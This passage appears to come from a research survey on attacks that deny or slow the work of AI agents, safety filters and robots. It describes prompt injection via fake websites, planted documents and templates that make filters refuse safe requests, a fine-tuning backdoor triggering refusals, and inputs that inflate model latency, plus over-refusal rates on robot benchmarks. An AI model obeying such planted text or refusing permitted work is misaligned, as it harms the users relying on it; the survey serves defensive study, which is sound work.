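The agents don't loop for long. They ran on CrewAI, an open-source framework for coordinating agents. When one agent hands a task to another in CrewAI, the request stays open until the other agent answers. If the shopping agent makes a new request while the first is still open, the first is never answered, which causes an error that ends the whole run.

An agent working alone is immune to this attack because it has no other agent to hand the task to, although a page could still trick it into reloading forever. The table shows how often the attack crashed runs by the group of agents. Each figure comes from 12 runs, so one run changes it by about 8 percentage points.

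| Model behind the agents | Ordinary instructions (%) | Instructions with security rules (%) | Extra planning before acting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83 | 67 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 42 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Security rules nearly eliminated the problem for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but helped the two GPT models much less. Extra planning didn't reliably help any model. In some of the study's attack runs, it seemed to make the agents more firmly treat the attacker's request as a genuine requirement.

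Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the second site, and it warned the user in 92 percent of runs. But in every run without the security rules, it revealed its own role to the first site, and Malla and Siby suspect that a less obvious trick could exploit this information. The GPT models never warned the user, even when they resisted the attack. A user whose agents crashed would have seen only a technical error.

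Malla and Siby argue for controls that don't depend on a model recognizing the attack. For example, the framework could refuse any handover to an agent that is already waiting for an answer. That should prevent this crash whichever model the agents use, so the attack relies partly on a software fault. But it also requires the agents to believe the fake sites. The study tested only one framework and one way of organizing the agents.

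### Fixing the plan before reading anything

When planted text does harm by changing what an agent decides to do next, one possible defense is to have the agent make those decisions before it reads any of the text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs by looking at the screen.

The system has two main models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short computer program. A second model receives the screen but can only answer questions written into the plan, such as where the search box is or whether a cookie notice is visible. Separate software follows the plan and uses the answers to choose between branches the planner has already written. An attacker can't add a step, so a message telling the agent to close the page should have no effect unless the plan already allows for closing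 it.

The planner has to anticipate everything that might appear on the screen, so its plans are long, averaging 213 lines and about 40 branches. The system also completes fewer tasks on the first attempt. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 60 of the 339 automatically scored tasks in the OSWorld benchmark by itself. With the fixed plan, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. The improvement of up to 19 percent that Foerster and colleagues report for small models compares three attempts with one. The loss was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 109 tasks it could solve without the defense, the protected system solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

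The plan still depends on the second model's output, which an attacker can manipulate. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Plans for web tasks usually include a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's page without departing from its original plan.

They conclude that a single misdirected lookup is enough for denial of service, because it can send the agent down a branch where it can't finish the task. Stealing money would be much harder, because the user's plan would already have to include a payment and the attacker would need to falsify at least two answers consistently. They reached this conclusion by analyzing the plans and did not measure how often tasks failed, but the cookie experiment shows that such misdirection is possible.

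The same weakness would probably affect the landing drone in Burbano and colleagues' study. A fixed plan might be to ask which roof is safe and then land there. The misleading sign only needs to change the answer to that question, not the plan.

Foerster and colleagues added two checks on the second model's answers. The first compared the answers with the page's underlying structure, and the second also had another model examine the screenshot. The first caught the fake cookie notice in 6 of 10 runs, and the second caught a different version of it in 5 of 10. When a check detects a possible attack, the system stops the plan and returns a record to the user. This protects the user from a malicious page but leaves the task unfinished, which is the goal of an availability attack. The first check also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second on 3, mostly because they mistook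 real cookie notices for fake ones.

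## Can a safety filter be made to refuse legitimate tasks?

Attackers can make a safety filter refuse legitimate tasks, at least in text systems. Foerster and colleagues' checks wrongly stopped a few harmless tasks even without an attacker. Other researchers have deliberately made some filters reject nearly every safe request and made others take minutes to return a verdict. None of these experiments involved a robot.

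### How a filter decides

Developers block dangerous requests mainly by training the model to refuse them and by adding a guardrail, a separate program that checks requests or actions. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that receives a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, such as violent crimes, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Simpler guardrails look for forbidden words, while more elaborate ones write out an analysis before giving a verdict.

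A safety filter can fail by letting a dangerous request through (a false negative), which is what a jailbreak tries to achieve, or by blocking a safe one (a false positive). Filters block safe requests even when nobody attacks them, which researchers call over-refusal. An attacker who can reliably cause false positives can mount a denial-of-action attack.

### A few words that block almost every request

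In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) attacked filters through the prompt template, stored text that a chat program combines with whatever the user types. If an attacker adds a few words to the template, every request contains them.

Let f be the filter, which outputs 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. For every safe request u, the attacker wants

f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + t′) = 1

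where t is the original template and t′ is the altered one. The first condition separates the attack from over-refusal, because the filter has to accept the request when the template is intact.

The search for the extra words starts with an openly harmful request that the filter already rejects. It then replaces and deletes tokens, round after round, to reduce a loss:

loss = rejection term + 0.0001 × length² + 0.1 × similarity

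The rejection term is low if the filter is likely to answer "unsafe" to a sample of safe requests. Length is measured in characters, and similarity measures how close the text still is in meaning to the harmful request it started from. On Llama Guard 3, a standard gradient attack produced texts averaging 179 characters, while the full method's texts averaged 40. The length penalty is about 3.2 for a text of 179 characters and 0.16 for one of 40.

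The table shows the share of safe requests that each filter rejected when the attacker knew the filter's parameters. The requests included general questions, mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Vicuna is a chatbot that relies on its own refusal training.

| Filter | Added at the end, any characters (%) | Added at the end, English words only (%) | Added at the end, toxic words also banned (%) | Random position, toxic words also banned (%) |
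|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3 | 93.1 | 81.3 | 39.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 64.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 88.5 |

According to the paper's summary, "seemingly safe" text of about 30 characters blocks over 97 percent of requests on Llama Guard 3. That result comes from the setting that allowed toxic words, and the published example is a nonsense string that still names a serious crime. Banning such words lengthened the text to 49 characters but did not make it less effective. Either version would probably look odd to someone who opened the template.

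The newest of the three Llama Guard versions was the easiest to attack. The average success rate across the six settings with mixed tasks rose from about 72 percent on the first version to 92 percent on the third. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had paid little attention to false positives. They also found that short requests were easier to block than long ones, which matters for robots because people usually give them short commands.

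### What the attacker needs

Llama Guard's parameters are public, so the harder part for an attacker is getting access to the template. The attacker might exploit a flaw in the user's software or persuade the user to download a bad template. AnythingLLM, a program for building chat applications, had 46 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, most of them involving unauthorized access to files. Someone who can write to those files could also break the program, but Zhang and colleagues argue that an altered template is harder to notice. If an agent adds the contents of a file to its prompt, the attacker may only need to control that file.

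The attack is much weaker when the attacker can't access the filter's parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by trying words and observing the responses. With the text placed at the end of the request, they blocked 85.1 percent of requests on Llama Guard 3, 52.7 percent on GPT-3.5 and 15.5 percent on GPT-4o. Text made for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8 percent of requests on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7 percent on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons before it answers, but this is doubtful, since GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense.

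They also poisoned the chatbots' training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples. Ten examples of a safe question followed by a refusal led GPT-3.5 to refuse 57.4 percent of safe requests. With 20 examples, they planted a backdoor triggered by a polite, ordinary sentence, and GPT-3.5 then refused 77.8 percent of the safe requests that contained that sentence. The paper's introduction attributes this result to "ChatGPT", but the rates for GPT-4o were only 2.3 and 12.5 percent.

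Two existing defenses against jailbreaks did more harm than good. One makes random changes to the request, and the other adds text optimized to counteract the attacker's. Both reduced the attack's success, but with either one in place, the filters caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and blocked more than 10 percent of safe ones. Inspecting the template is a better remedy, although the polite trigger sentence would be easy to overlook. The filters in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

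### Documents that keep a question from being answered

An attacker doesn't need access to the user's template if the system looks up documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for the documents closest to the user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding one "blocker" document to the collection can stop the model from answering. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary.

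The blocker has two parts. The first repeats the expected question, which makes the search software retrieve the document. This worked more than 97 percent of the time, and the software never retrieved a blocker for an unrelated question. The second part makes the model give one of three excuses: it lacks information, the answer would be unsafe, or the answer would be misleading.

The second part can be a plain order to ignore the other documents. Shafran and colleagues also developed a method that uses no instruction. It starts with 50 meaningless tokens. In each round, it tries 32 random replacements for one token and keeps whichever moves the system's response closest to the chosen excuse. The attacker needn't know which models the system uses, but must know the exact question and be able to edit the document repeatedly. The search can run for 1,000 rounds, or about 32,000 queries, which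 the operator of a small service might notice.

Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on an existing measure of safety tended to be easier to block. They think this is because the attack partly exploits a model's tendency to decline unsafe questions. Users are unlikely to be suspicious of a refusal, because language models often refuse and a refusal contains no false statement to check.

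*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) uses the model's refusal training more directly. Its attack, MutedRAG, plants a simple jailbreak request in the document collection. When the software retrieves it, the model receives a forbidden request alongside the user's harmless question and refuses to answer. The same planted text can block almost any question, whereas Shafran and colleagues have to make a new blocker for each one.

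### Trapping a filter in its own analysis

An attacker can also block an agent by keeping its filter from finishing. Some agents send each proposed action to a language model, which analyzes the situation before allowing or blocking the action. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such filters write far longer analyses than usual while the agent waited.

A typical guardrail lists kinds of risk, assesses each one, weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. Their attack plants a template for a longer version of this analysis on a web page or in a file, and the guardrail fills in every part. Earlier attacks used distractions such as difficult puzzles, which mostly had little effect because the guardrail's task was to judge the action. Six such attacks lengthened the analysis by at most 20 percent.

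A language model proposes variations of the attack text, and a search program keeps those that make TS-Guard-8B, an open guardrail model, write the longest analyses. Zhou and colleagues then tested the resulting text on other models. The analyses were 13 to 63 times as long as those for harmless text of the same length. The researchers describe this as an increase in tokens, but they counted characters. They also say that the attack carried over to eight other models, but they report results for only seven besides TS-Guard-8B.

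Measurements inside the model suggest why it doesn't stop. During the long analyses, the model's attention to section headings in its own output was 9.6 times its normal level, and its average uncertainty about the next token fell from 0.264 to 0.132 bits. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had stopped reasoning and was mechanically filling in a form. Phrases that discouraged it from taking shortcuts were especially important, and removing them shortened the analyses by 83 percent.

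### When several agents share one filter

Gu and colleagues note that guardrails are often shared, so an attack that slows the check for one user also delays the others. Zhou and colleagues tested this with four agents that took turns using one guardrail. Text planted for one agent kept the guardrail busy for more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the group completed 23.3 percent less work in the same time. Zhou and colleagues say the attack can paralyze a whole system, but this experiment shows a considerable slowdown rather than paralysis.

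The largest delay in these multi-agent tests was 148 times the normal duration, but the averages ranged from 1.6 times, for text in the user's instruction, to 10.3 times, for text in a tool's output.

The planted text can also cause wrong verdicts. OpenHands, an agent that writes software, rates the risk of its own actions. It rated none of them high-risk in normal use, but wrongly rated some high-risk after reading a poisoned file. A system that blocks high-risk actions would have refused legitimate work.

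If a safety filter has a time limit, the agent must either proceed with unchecked actions or block them when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested both options with a web agent on ten shopping tasks. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack with no time limit, it completed four, but the average time per step rose from 1.3 to 35.3 seconds. With a 30-second limit that let unchecked actions proceed, it completed six, but one was a purchase in which 10 of the 11 checks had timed out. When unchecked actions were blocked instead, the agent lost 34 of its 55 actions and completed three tasks. Ten tasks are too few to measure these effects precisely, but the purchase shows how an attack on availability can cause a safety failure.

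A program that detects prompt injection also failed to catch the planted text. It gave the text less than a 0.1 percent chance of being an injection, probably because the text reads like ordinary safety guidance. Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable guardrail makes matters worse because it follows the planted form more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the planted text multiplied GPT-4o-mini's output by 39.3 but that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 4.5.

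Filters that give short answers held up better. ShieldAgent, a guardrail for desktop agents, normally stops after about 170 tokens. Zhou and colleagues made it produce 18 times as much text, but only by forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point. An attacker who can only plant text, which is all their threat model allows, couldn't do this.

### How often do robots refuse harmless instructions?

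Research on robots has measured ordinary over-refusal, which seems to be fairly rare in simple tests. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 590 images of scenes such as kitchens, workplaces and roads with one harmful and one harmless instruction that a robot could carry out there. The models only had to answer "okay" or "deny", and no robot moved.

| Model | Harmless instructions refused (%) | Harmful instructions refused (%) |
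|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 2.4 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.9 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.1 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.5 | 96.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.1 | 98.3 |

The strictest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also refused more harmless instructions than any other. But stricter models don't always refuse more harmless instructions, since GPT-5.4 Nano refused more harmful instructions and fewer harmless ones than Gemini Robotics-ER.

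These rates may understate how often harmless instructions would be refused in everyday use, because many of the test instructions explicitly include precautions. One tells the robot to stop when a person enters its path, and another tells it to blur faces before saving its records. A harmless request to bring someone a kitchen knife would be a harder test. The rates also vary between experiments. Gemini Robotics-ER refused 2.4 percent of harmless instructions in the comparison above, but about 6.3 percent in the unprotected condition of a later experiment by Yeke and colleagues.

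That later experiment tested the same model with two added defenses: a set of safety instructions from Google, and RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks plans against rules and a description of the surroundings. With RoboGuard, the model accepted every harmless instruction. Google's safety instructions increased wrong refusals on only one of the six datasets.

### A filter built for robots

A robot's prompt usually contains the user's instruction within a long description of the robot's body, abilities and task. Because the description is mostly harmless, a filter that judges the whole prompt can miss a dangerous instruction. *Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents Pinpoint, a filter designed to judge only the instruction.

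Pinpoint marks where the instruction begins and ends. While the robot's language model processes the prompt, Pinpoint takes the model's internal signals for only the marked words from a middle layer. A small classifier uses these signals to label the instruction as safe or malicious, and a malicious label stops the model at once. The researchers trained and tested it on instructions for drones and household robots, using ten language models.

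Pinpoint wrongly blocked an average of 6.0 percent of safe instructions when tested with robot descriptions that weren't in its training data, compared with 13.0 to 28.3 percent for three earlier methods. It missed 4.9 percent of malicious instructions and took about 0.002 seconds per check.

Even wrongly refusing 6 percent of safe instructions could be a nuisance in a home, where almost every instruction is safe. If one instruction in a thousand were malicious, a filter with these error rates would refuse about 60 safe instructions for each malicious one it blocked. With so many ordinary errors, the owner might not notice a few more caused by an attacker.

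### Would the attacks work on a robot?

The two robot studies don't show whether an attacker can make a safety filter refuse legitimate tasks, because neither tested an attacker who wanted to cause refusals. RoboJailBench tests four attacks meant to make the robot accept harmful instructions, and Pinpoint's false positives are ordinary mistakes. All the evidence here on deliberately caused refusals and slowed filters therefore comes from chatbots, document search and software agents.

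Pinpoint's design suggests that some of the attacks would fail against it. It produces no written analysis, so planted text couldn't make that analysis longer. It also bases its verdict on the signals at the last word of the instruction, and in eight of the ten models those signals depend only on earlier words. On those models, text added after the marked instruction couldn't affect the verdict, though that position worked best against the first Llama Guard. Text before the instruction still could, and so could any text that got inside the markers, such as a stranger's speech that the robot treated as part of the user's command.

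A robot that uses a language model to analyze each action would be more exposed to the slowdown, particularly if the guardrail also receives text from signs or retrieved documents. But replacing the language model with a quick classifier might make it easier for an attacker to cause false positives, since Llama Guard gives very short answers and was easy to fool. Researchers could easily test both effects by giving each of RoboJailBench's 590 harmless instructions to a filtered robot model, with and without the attacker's text, and measuring the additional refusals and waiting time.

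## When does a slowed model become a stopped robot?

A slowed model stops a robot when the delay lasts longer than both the robot's timing slack and the movements it has already planned. Researchers have repeatedly slowed multimodal models, sometimes more than tenfold, but most experiments measured only the model. The main exceptions are studies of the perception software in self-driving cars, usually in a simulator. For robot arms, the most direct evidence comes from a study without an attacker, in which a delay of a tenth of a second nearly halved the success rate on one task.

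### Four ways to make a model work longer

Gu and colleagues argue that most latency attacks work by giving one stage of the system more items to process than a harmless input of the same size would. The items may be output tokens, reasoning steps or detected objects.

The simplest method is to delay the end-of-sequence token. If this token had the same probability p at every position in a model's answer, the average answer would be 1/p tokens long, which is 50 tokens if p is 2 percent and 400 if p is 0.25 percent. The actual probability varies by position, but the example shows that an attacker can get a much longer answer without reducing the token's probability to zero.

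Delaying the end-of-sequence token becomes harder as the answer grows, because the attacker's influence weakens. A second method traps the model in a repetition loop, where each repetition makes another the most likely continuation. LoopLLM, an attack on text models, reached over 90 percent of the maximum output length this way, compared with about 20 percent for attacks that only delayed the token.

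The third method makes a reasoning model write more intermediate steps before it answers, which an attacker can do without changing the answer. The fourth targets object detectors, which many cars and robots use to find people and obstacles. If the detector reports thousands of objects that don't exist, the software that processes its results has far more to do.

Gu and colleagues trace this research to sponge examples from 2021, which are inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. On language models, they often increased both about thirtyfold, mainly by increasing the number of tokens. In one demonstration, they raised a cloud translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Image models were much less affected. A later study found an energy increase of at most about 3 percent on image classifiers and couldn't reproduce the original results.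 An attacker can't lengthen a classifier's output because it is only a label. A VLM responds to an image with text, so an attacker who controls the image can try to make the response longer.

### Images that lengthen the answer

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, first confirmed that a VLM's energy use and response time rise roughly in line with the length of its output. They then used the models' parameters to calculate small changes to an image that would lengthen the output. Their search minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

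loss = λ₁ × (average probability of the end-of-sequence token) + λ₂ × (distance from a uniform choice of tokens) − λ₃ × (diversity of the model's internal states)

The first term delays the end of the answer by making the end-of-sequence token less likely. But each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that begins with its usual short sentence still tends to finish it as usual. The other two terms lead the model away from that sentence by making its choice of tokens less certain and more varied.

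Four VLMs wrote captions for 1,000 images from each of two standard collections. Altering the images made the captions 7.87 times as long on average for the first collection and 8.56 times for the second. Gu and colleagues report that responses on the first collection took about 2 to 24 times as long, depending on the model. All four models are now several generations old.

The long captions contained invented details, which a user might notice. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to hide the extra output. Its altered images make a VLM give a normal answer and then repeat a special token until it reaches the length limit. Chat software usually removes special tokens before displaying text, so the user sees an ordinary answer and may blame the network for the delay. To make an image work with any question, the attack optimizes it against varied questions and the model's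 normal answers to them, much as FreezeVLA uses many instructions.

The table compares average output lengths, in tokens, for harmless images and for the two attacks.

| Model | Harmless image | Verbose Images | Hidden Tail | Hidden Tail, visible part | Response time with Hidden Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80 | 475 | 1,543 | 160 | 18.1 times normal |
| MiMo-VL | 324 | 1,224 | 1,831 | 468 | 5.7 times normal |
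| Gemma 3 | 212 | 1,079 | 1,495 | 298 | 7.0 times normal |

The paper's headline figure, an output 19.2 times as long as normal, comes from Qwen2.5-VL, which gives the shortest normal answers. MiMo-VL produced more tokens under attack, but its output was only 5.7 times as long. The visible part of the output also grew to between 1.4 and 2.0 times its normal length, so the attack isn't completely hidden.

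Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes such images online, where search tools and agents might pick them up. But their method alters the image data after the model's software has resized and normalized it, so an attacker who can only publish a picture file would have to make the changes survive that processing. The attack also needs the model's parameters. VLMInferSlow, which needs only the ability to submit inputs, made the same three models' answers just 1.4 to 2.1 times as long.

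LingoLoop extends these methods by trapping multimodal models in repetitive output that fills the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. VidDoS extends them to models that process video. An attacker wouldn't have time to calculate a new change for every frame, so VidDoS uses a single patch, calculated in advance, that works on any video. Gu and colleagues report that it made three video models produce over 205 times as many tokens and take over 15 times as long.

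### Planted puzzles, slow transcripts and a hidden trigger

OverThink makes a reasoning model do extra work without altering an image. The attacker puts a decoy problem, such as a puzzle, on a web page or in another public source that the model will read while answering a user's question. The model works on the decoy too but still answers the user correctly. Decoys written without regard to the surrounding text increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times, and decoys adapted to the text increased it by up to 7.8 times. A robot whose planner is a reasoning model could also read a written puzzle through its camera, but OverThink's results come from text applications.

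Attackers can also exploit the tools, or external programs, that an agent calls. The Beyond Max Tokens attack made small edits to a tool's description that led agents to call tools over and over, using more than 60,000 tokens and up to 658 times the normal cost. The agents still completed their tasks, so checking only the results would have found nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues' attack on safety filters similarly multiplied the length of the filters' analyses.

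Attacks can slow speech recognition too. SlothSpeech makes small changes to a recording that lengthen the transcript, and the software took up to 40 times as long to process the altered recording. If a robot like the one in Steinberg and Gal's simulation waits for each transcript before choosing an action, this delay would hold up all its later actions, possibly including its response to a real order to stop.

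The reflection backdoor, the hidden trigger in a driving VLM described earlier, has been shown to lengthen the model's output and increase computing time, but it has not been shown to make a car brake too late.

### Extra objects in front of a car

An object detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes and removes duplicates. In the worst case it compares every pair of boxes, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes, the same formula as for colliding items in a hash table.

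An attack called Groundswell increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000. This raised the formula's maximum number of comparisons from about 5,000 to 180 million. But total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because processors can make many comparisons at once and the detector's other work stayed the same. The detector also kept only 18 percent of its original detections, so this version of the attack damaged integrity as well as availability. A later re-evaluation of several similar attacks found that they rarely carry over to other detectors.

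Cars also run a tracker, which matches the objects in each new image with those in earlier ones. False objects can do more damage here because the tracker keeps them in memory for a while. SlowTrack, which exploits this, made the tracking stage 453.8 times as slow on average and the whole camera system 28.4 times as slow. In a driving simulator, cars under this attack crashed in about 95 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent under earlier attacks.

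The crash rate doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because SlowTrack also reduces tracking accuracy. When other researchers measured the attack on a small onboard computer, the time taken by the tracking stage rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, and a standard tracking accuracy score fell from 57.19 to 1.08. A car that has lost track of almost everything around it might crash even if its software runs on time.

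Some attacks on cars use physical equipment. SlowPerception and DetStorm use a projector to create false objects. CP-FREEZER sends manipulated data over the radio link through which cars share what they detect, and was tested on a physical vehicle testbed. The table shows measurements from the main attacks. All figures except those for Verbose Images and Hidden Tail are secondhand, from Gu and colleagues' survey.

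| Attack | Reported effect | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images | Answers 7.87 and 8.56 times as long on average | Model only |
| Hidden Tail | Answers up to 19.2 times as long | Model only |
| LingoLoop | Output that fills the context window | Model only |
| VidDoS | Over 205 times the tokens and 15 times the response time | Model only |
| OverThink | Up to 46 times the reasoning tokens | Model only |
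| SlothSpeech | Up to 40 times the response time | Model only |
| Reflection backdoor | Abnormally long responses from a driving VLM | Model only |
| DetStorm | Delays of up to 8.1 seconds | The computer that runs the detector |
| SlowTrack | Camera system 28.4 times as slow; crashes in about 95 percent of cases | Driving simulator |
| SlowPerception | Average delay of 2.5 seconds; collisions in 97 percent of cases | Projector tests and driving simulator |
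| CP-FREEZER | Over 90 times the delay, or more than 3 seconds per image | Physical vehicle testbed |

None of these results comes from a car in ordinary traffic. And the attacks with the strongest evidence of physical consequences target detectors and trackers, not the language models that plan a robot's actions.

### How to measure a delay

Gu and colleagues write the amplification factor as a formula:

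amplification factor = M(attack input) / median of M(comparable harmless inputs)

M can be the number of tokens, the response time or the energy used. The harmless inputs should involve the same model, hardware and kind of task. ReasoningBomb, which presents an attack on reasoning models, shows why the comparison matters. It reports outputs 286.7 times as long as the attacker's own prompt, but 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary questions caused.

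A fair ratio can still mislead if the normal value is small. The DeepSloth attack forced a system to send images to the cloud instead of processing them on the device, which raised the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on each of two image collections. The amplification factor was 22 for the collection with a normal delay of 0.5 milliseconds and 1.5 for the one with a normal delay of 7.4 milliseconds.

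To find out whether a delay causes harm, we also need the deadline. Engineers of real-time systems use two measures:

slack = deadline − finish time

tardiness = the larger of 0 and (finish time − deadline)

Slack is positive when the answer arrives with time to spare and negative when it arrives too late. In an example with invented numbers, a robot's planner writes 40 tokens to choose an action, at 50 tokens per second, and has to finish within 2 seconds. The robot has 1 second of planned movement left when the planner starts. An attack then makes the output eight times as long, close to the average for Verbose Images.

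| | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 40 tokens | 320 tokens |
| Finish time | 0.8 s | 6.4 s |
| Slack | +1.2 s | −4.4 s |
| Tardiness | 0 s | 4.4 s |
| Time the robot waits | 0 s | 5.4 s |

The robot normally receives its next action before it finishes its current movement. Under attack, it moves for 1 second and then stands still for 5.4 seconds. This happens at every decision as long as the attacker's image stays in view.

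### Why a large slowdown may not matter

The planner in this example does nothing except write tokens, but most systems also spend time on other work. Let T be the normal total time, f the share of it that the attacked stage takes, and A that stage's amplification factor. If the stages run one after another, Gu and colleagues show that

total slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1)

The system misses a deadline D only if the total slowdown exceeds D/T, which in the example is 2/0.8 = 2.5. If writing tokens took a fifth of the 0.8 seconds, an eightfold increase in that time would slow the whole system by a factor of 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4. The robot would respond after 1.92 seconds and just meet its deadline.

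The same formula helps explain some of the published results. SlowTrack's two averages fit a tracker that normally takes about 6 percent of the total time. VidDoS's 205-fold increase in tokens and 15-fold increase in response time would fit a model that normally spends about 7 percent of its time generating tokens and the rest on work such as processing the video. The second estimate is rough because the two figures may not come from the same model.

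The amount of work an attacker can cause is also limited. TrackFlood, an attack on newer detectors that don't use non-maximum suppression, changed each pixel value by at most 8 in 255. With one tracker, this increased total time by 9 to 47 percent, and no image missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 in 255, which are much easier to see, total time rose by a factor of up to 13.54 and every image missed the deadline.

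An operator's cap on output length often limits attacks that lengthen text. NMTSloth examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 set this cap between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. When an attack reaches the cap, its amplification factor is roughly the cap divided by the normal length, so the factor reflects the operator's settings as much as the attack.

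Delays can also build up. In the separate test of SlowTrack, the number of objects in the tracker's memory grew from an average of about 20 to almost 1,700, and the tracker still has to process them after the attacker's input is gone. A series of delayed answers can be harmful even if a single one is not, so Gu and colleagues recommend reporting how many deadlines a system misses in a row and how long it takes to recover.

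An attack on one user of a shared computer can also delay the others. Some systems answer easy questions on the device and send difficult ones to a larger model in the cloud. An attack called GateDrain makes easy images look difficult, so more of them go to the cloud. In one experiment, this raised demand on the cloud model by a factor of only 2.16. But because the model was already near capacity, the slowest 1 percent of other users' requests took 2.26 to 12.8 times as long, depending on the pattern of arrivals. A fleet of robots that relies on one server could have the same problem, even if the attacker's image reaches only some of them.

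### A moving plate and a tenth of a second

The driving studies don't separate delay from bad perception. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for robot arms by adding a fixed delay to VLAs that otherwise work normally. It tests three open models, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, on four simulated tasks with moving objects, using delays from 0 to 250 milliseconds and 200 runs per condition.

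When objects moved at 10 centimeters per second, a 100-millisecond delay reduced π0.5's success rate at putting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5 to 40.5 percent. Its success rate at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5 to 74.0 percent. When the objects were almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rates by only a few percentage points.

A delay makes the robot act on an old image. In one task, the robot has to place a bowl within a 3-centimeter zone around the middle of a moving plate, and the plate moves 2 centimeters in 200 milliseconds. The robot also pauses while it waits for the model, so it falls behind the object it is trying to follow. Pauses did more harm when the arm had to pull open the drawer of a moving cabinet, a task that requires continuous movement.

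Wen and colleagues found that a delay has about the same effect as making the object move faster. They estimate success at speed v by looking up the success rate without a delay at speed λv, where

λ = 1 + a(s − s₀)/s₀ + b(I/H)

Here s is the average age of the image each movement is based on, s₀ is that average without a delay, I is the number of steps the robot waits, and H is the number it executes before switching to a new plan. The constants a and b are fitted to measurements for each model and task. For π0.5 and the plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. Each step lasts 50 milliseconds and the robot executes five at a time, so a 100-millisecond delay raises the average age from 2 steps to 4 and adds 2 steps of waiting. This gives λ = 1 + 0.33 + 0.13 = 1.46, which means the delay makes the task about as hard as if the plate moved 46 percent faster. The formula's typical error for π0.5 was 5.7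 percentage points.

The delays in these tests are much shorter than those in the latency attacks. In the invented example, the attack adds 5.6 seconds, during which a plate at the same speed would travel 56 centimeters. The formula has not been fitted to such long delays, but a robot that needs to place a bowl to within a few centimeters would have little chance. With stationary objects, the robot might just finish late. Wen and colleagues extended the time limit to allow for the pauses, so a task didn't count as failed just because the robot was slow.

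### What action chunks can absorb

A robot that plans movements in chunks of several at a time can keep moving while its model plans the next chunk. Many robots instead execute part of a chunk, stop, and wait for the next one, which engineers call synchronous execution. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) describes a robot that makes 20 movements per second and whose model needs about 150 milliseconds to plan. After every eight movements, it pauses for the time it would take to make three more. If planning took eight times as long, each cycle would last 1.6 seconds instead of 0.55, and the robot would need almost three times as long for the same movements.

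In asynchronous execution, the software requests the next chunk of movements before the current one runs out. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips the movements whose time has passed. Wen and colleagues tested this with a 200-millisecond delay on a task where the robot drops a package into a moving basket. Success rose from 48.5 to 81.5 percent for π0.5 and from 57.0 to 92.0 percent for MolmoAct2, but only from 30.0 to 32.0 percent for GR00T. At the same delay, asynchronous execution didn't consistently help with the plate or the moving bowl, because the robot was still acting on old images.

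If the delay is short, the software can also request a new chunk as soon as the last one arrives. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, a robot doing this acted on fresher images than a synchronous robot with no delay. But the model has to run much more often, which could strain a shared server.

The buffer doesn't last long. A chunk from π0.5 or MolmoAct2 had ten movements in these tests, or half a second, and one from GR00T had 16, or 0.8 seconds. The 1 second of planned movement in the example was generous. Chen gives a condition for a chunk to last until the next one arrives:

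2rd + s ≤ H

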